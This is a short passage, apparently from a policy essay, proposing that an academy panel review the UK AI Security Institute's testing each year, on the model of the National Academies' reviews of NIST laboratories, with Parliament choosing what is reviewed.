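An academy is better placed to judge the government's own testing. In the United States, panels from the National Academies have since 1959 reviewed the laboratories of what is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's AI institute. The reviewers visit, question the scientists and publish an opinion of the work without repeating the experiments. A British panel could do the same for the AI Security Institute once a year, with confidential access to its methods. But the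 American agency requests and pays for its reviews, so a British version would be more independent if Parliament chose what to review and the institute could not refuse.
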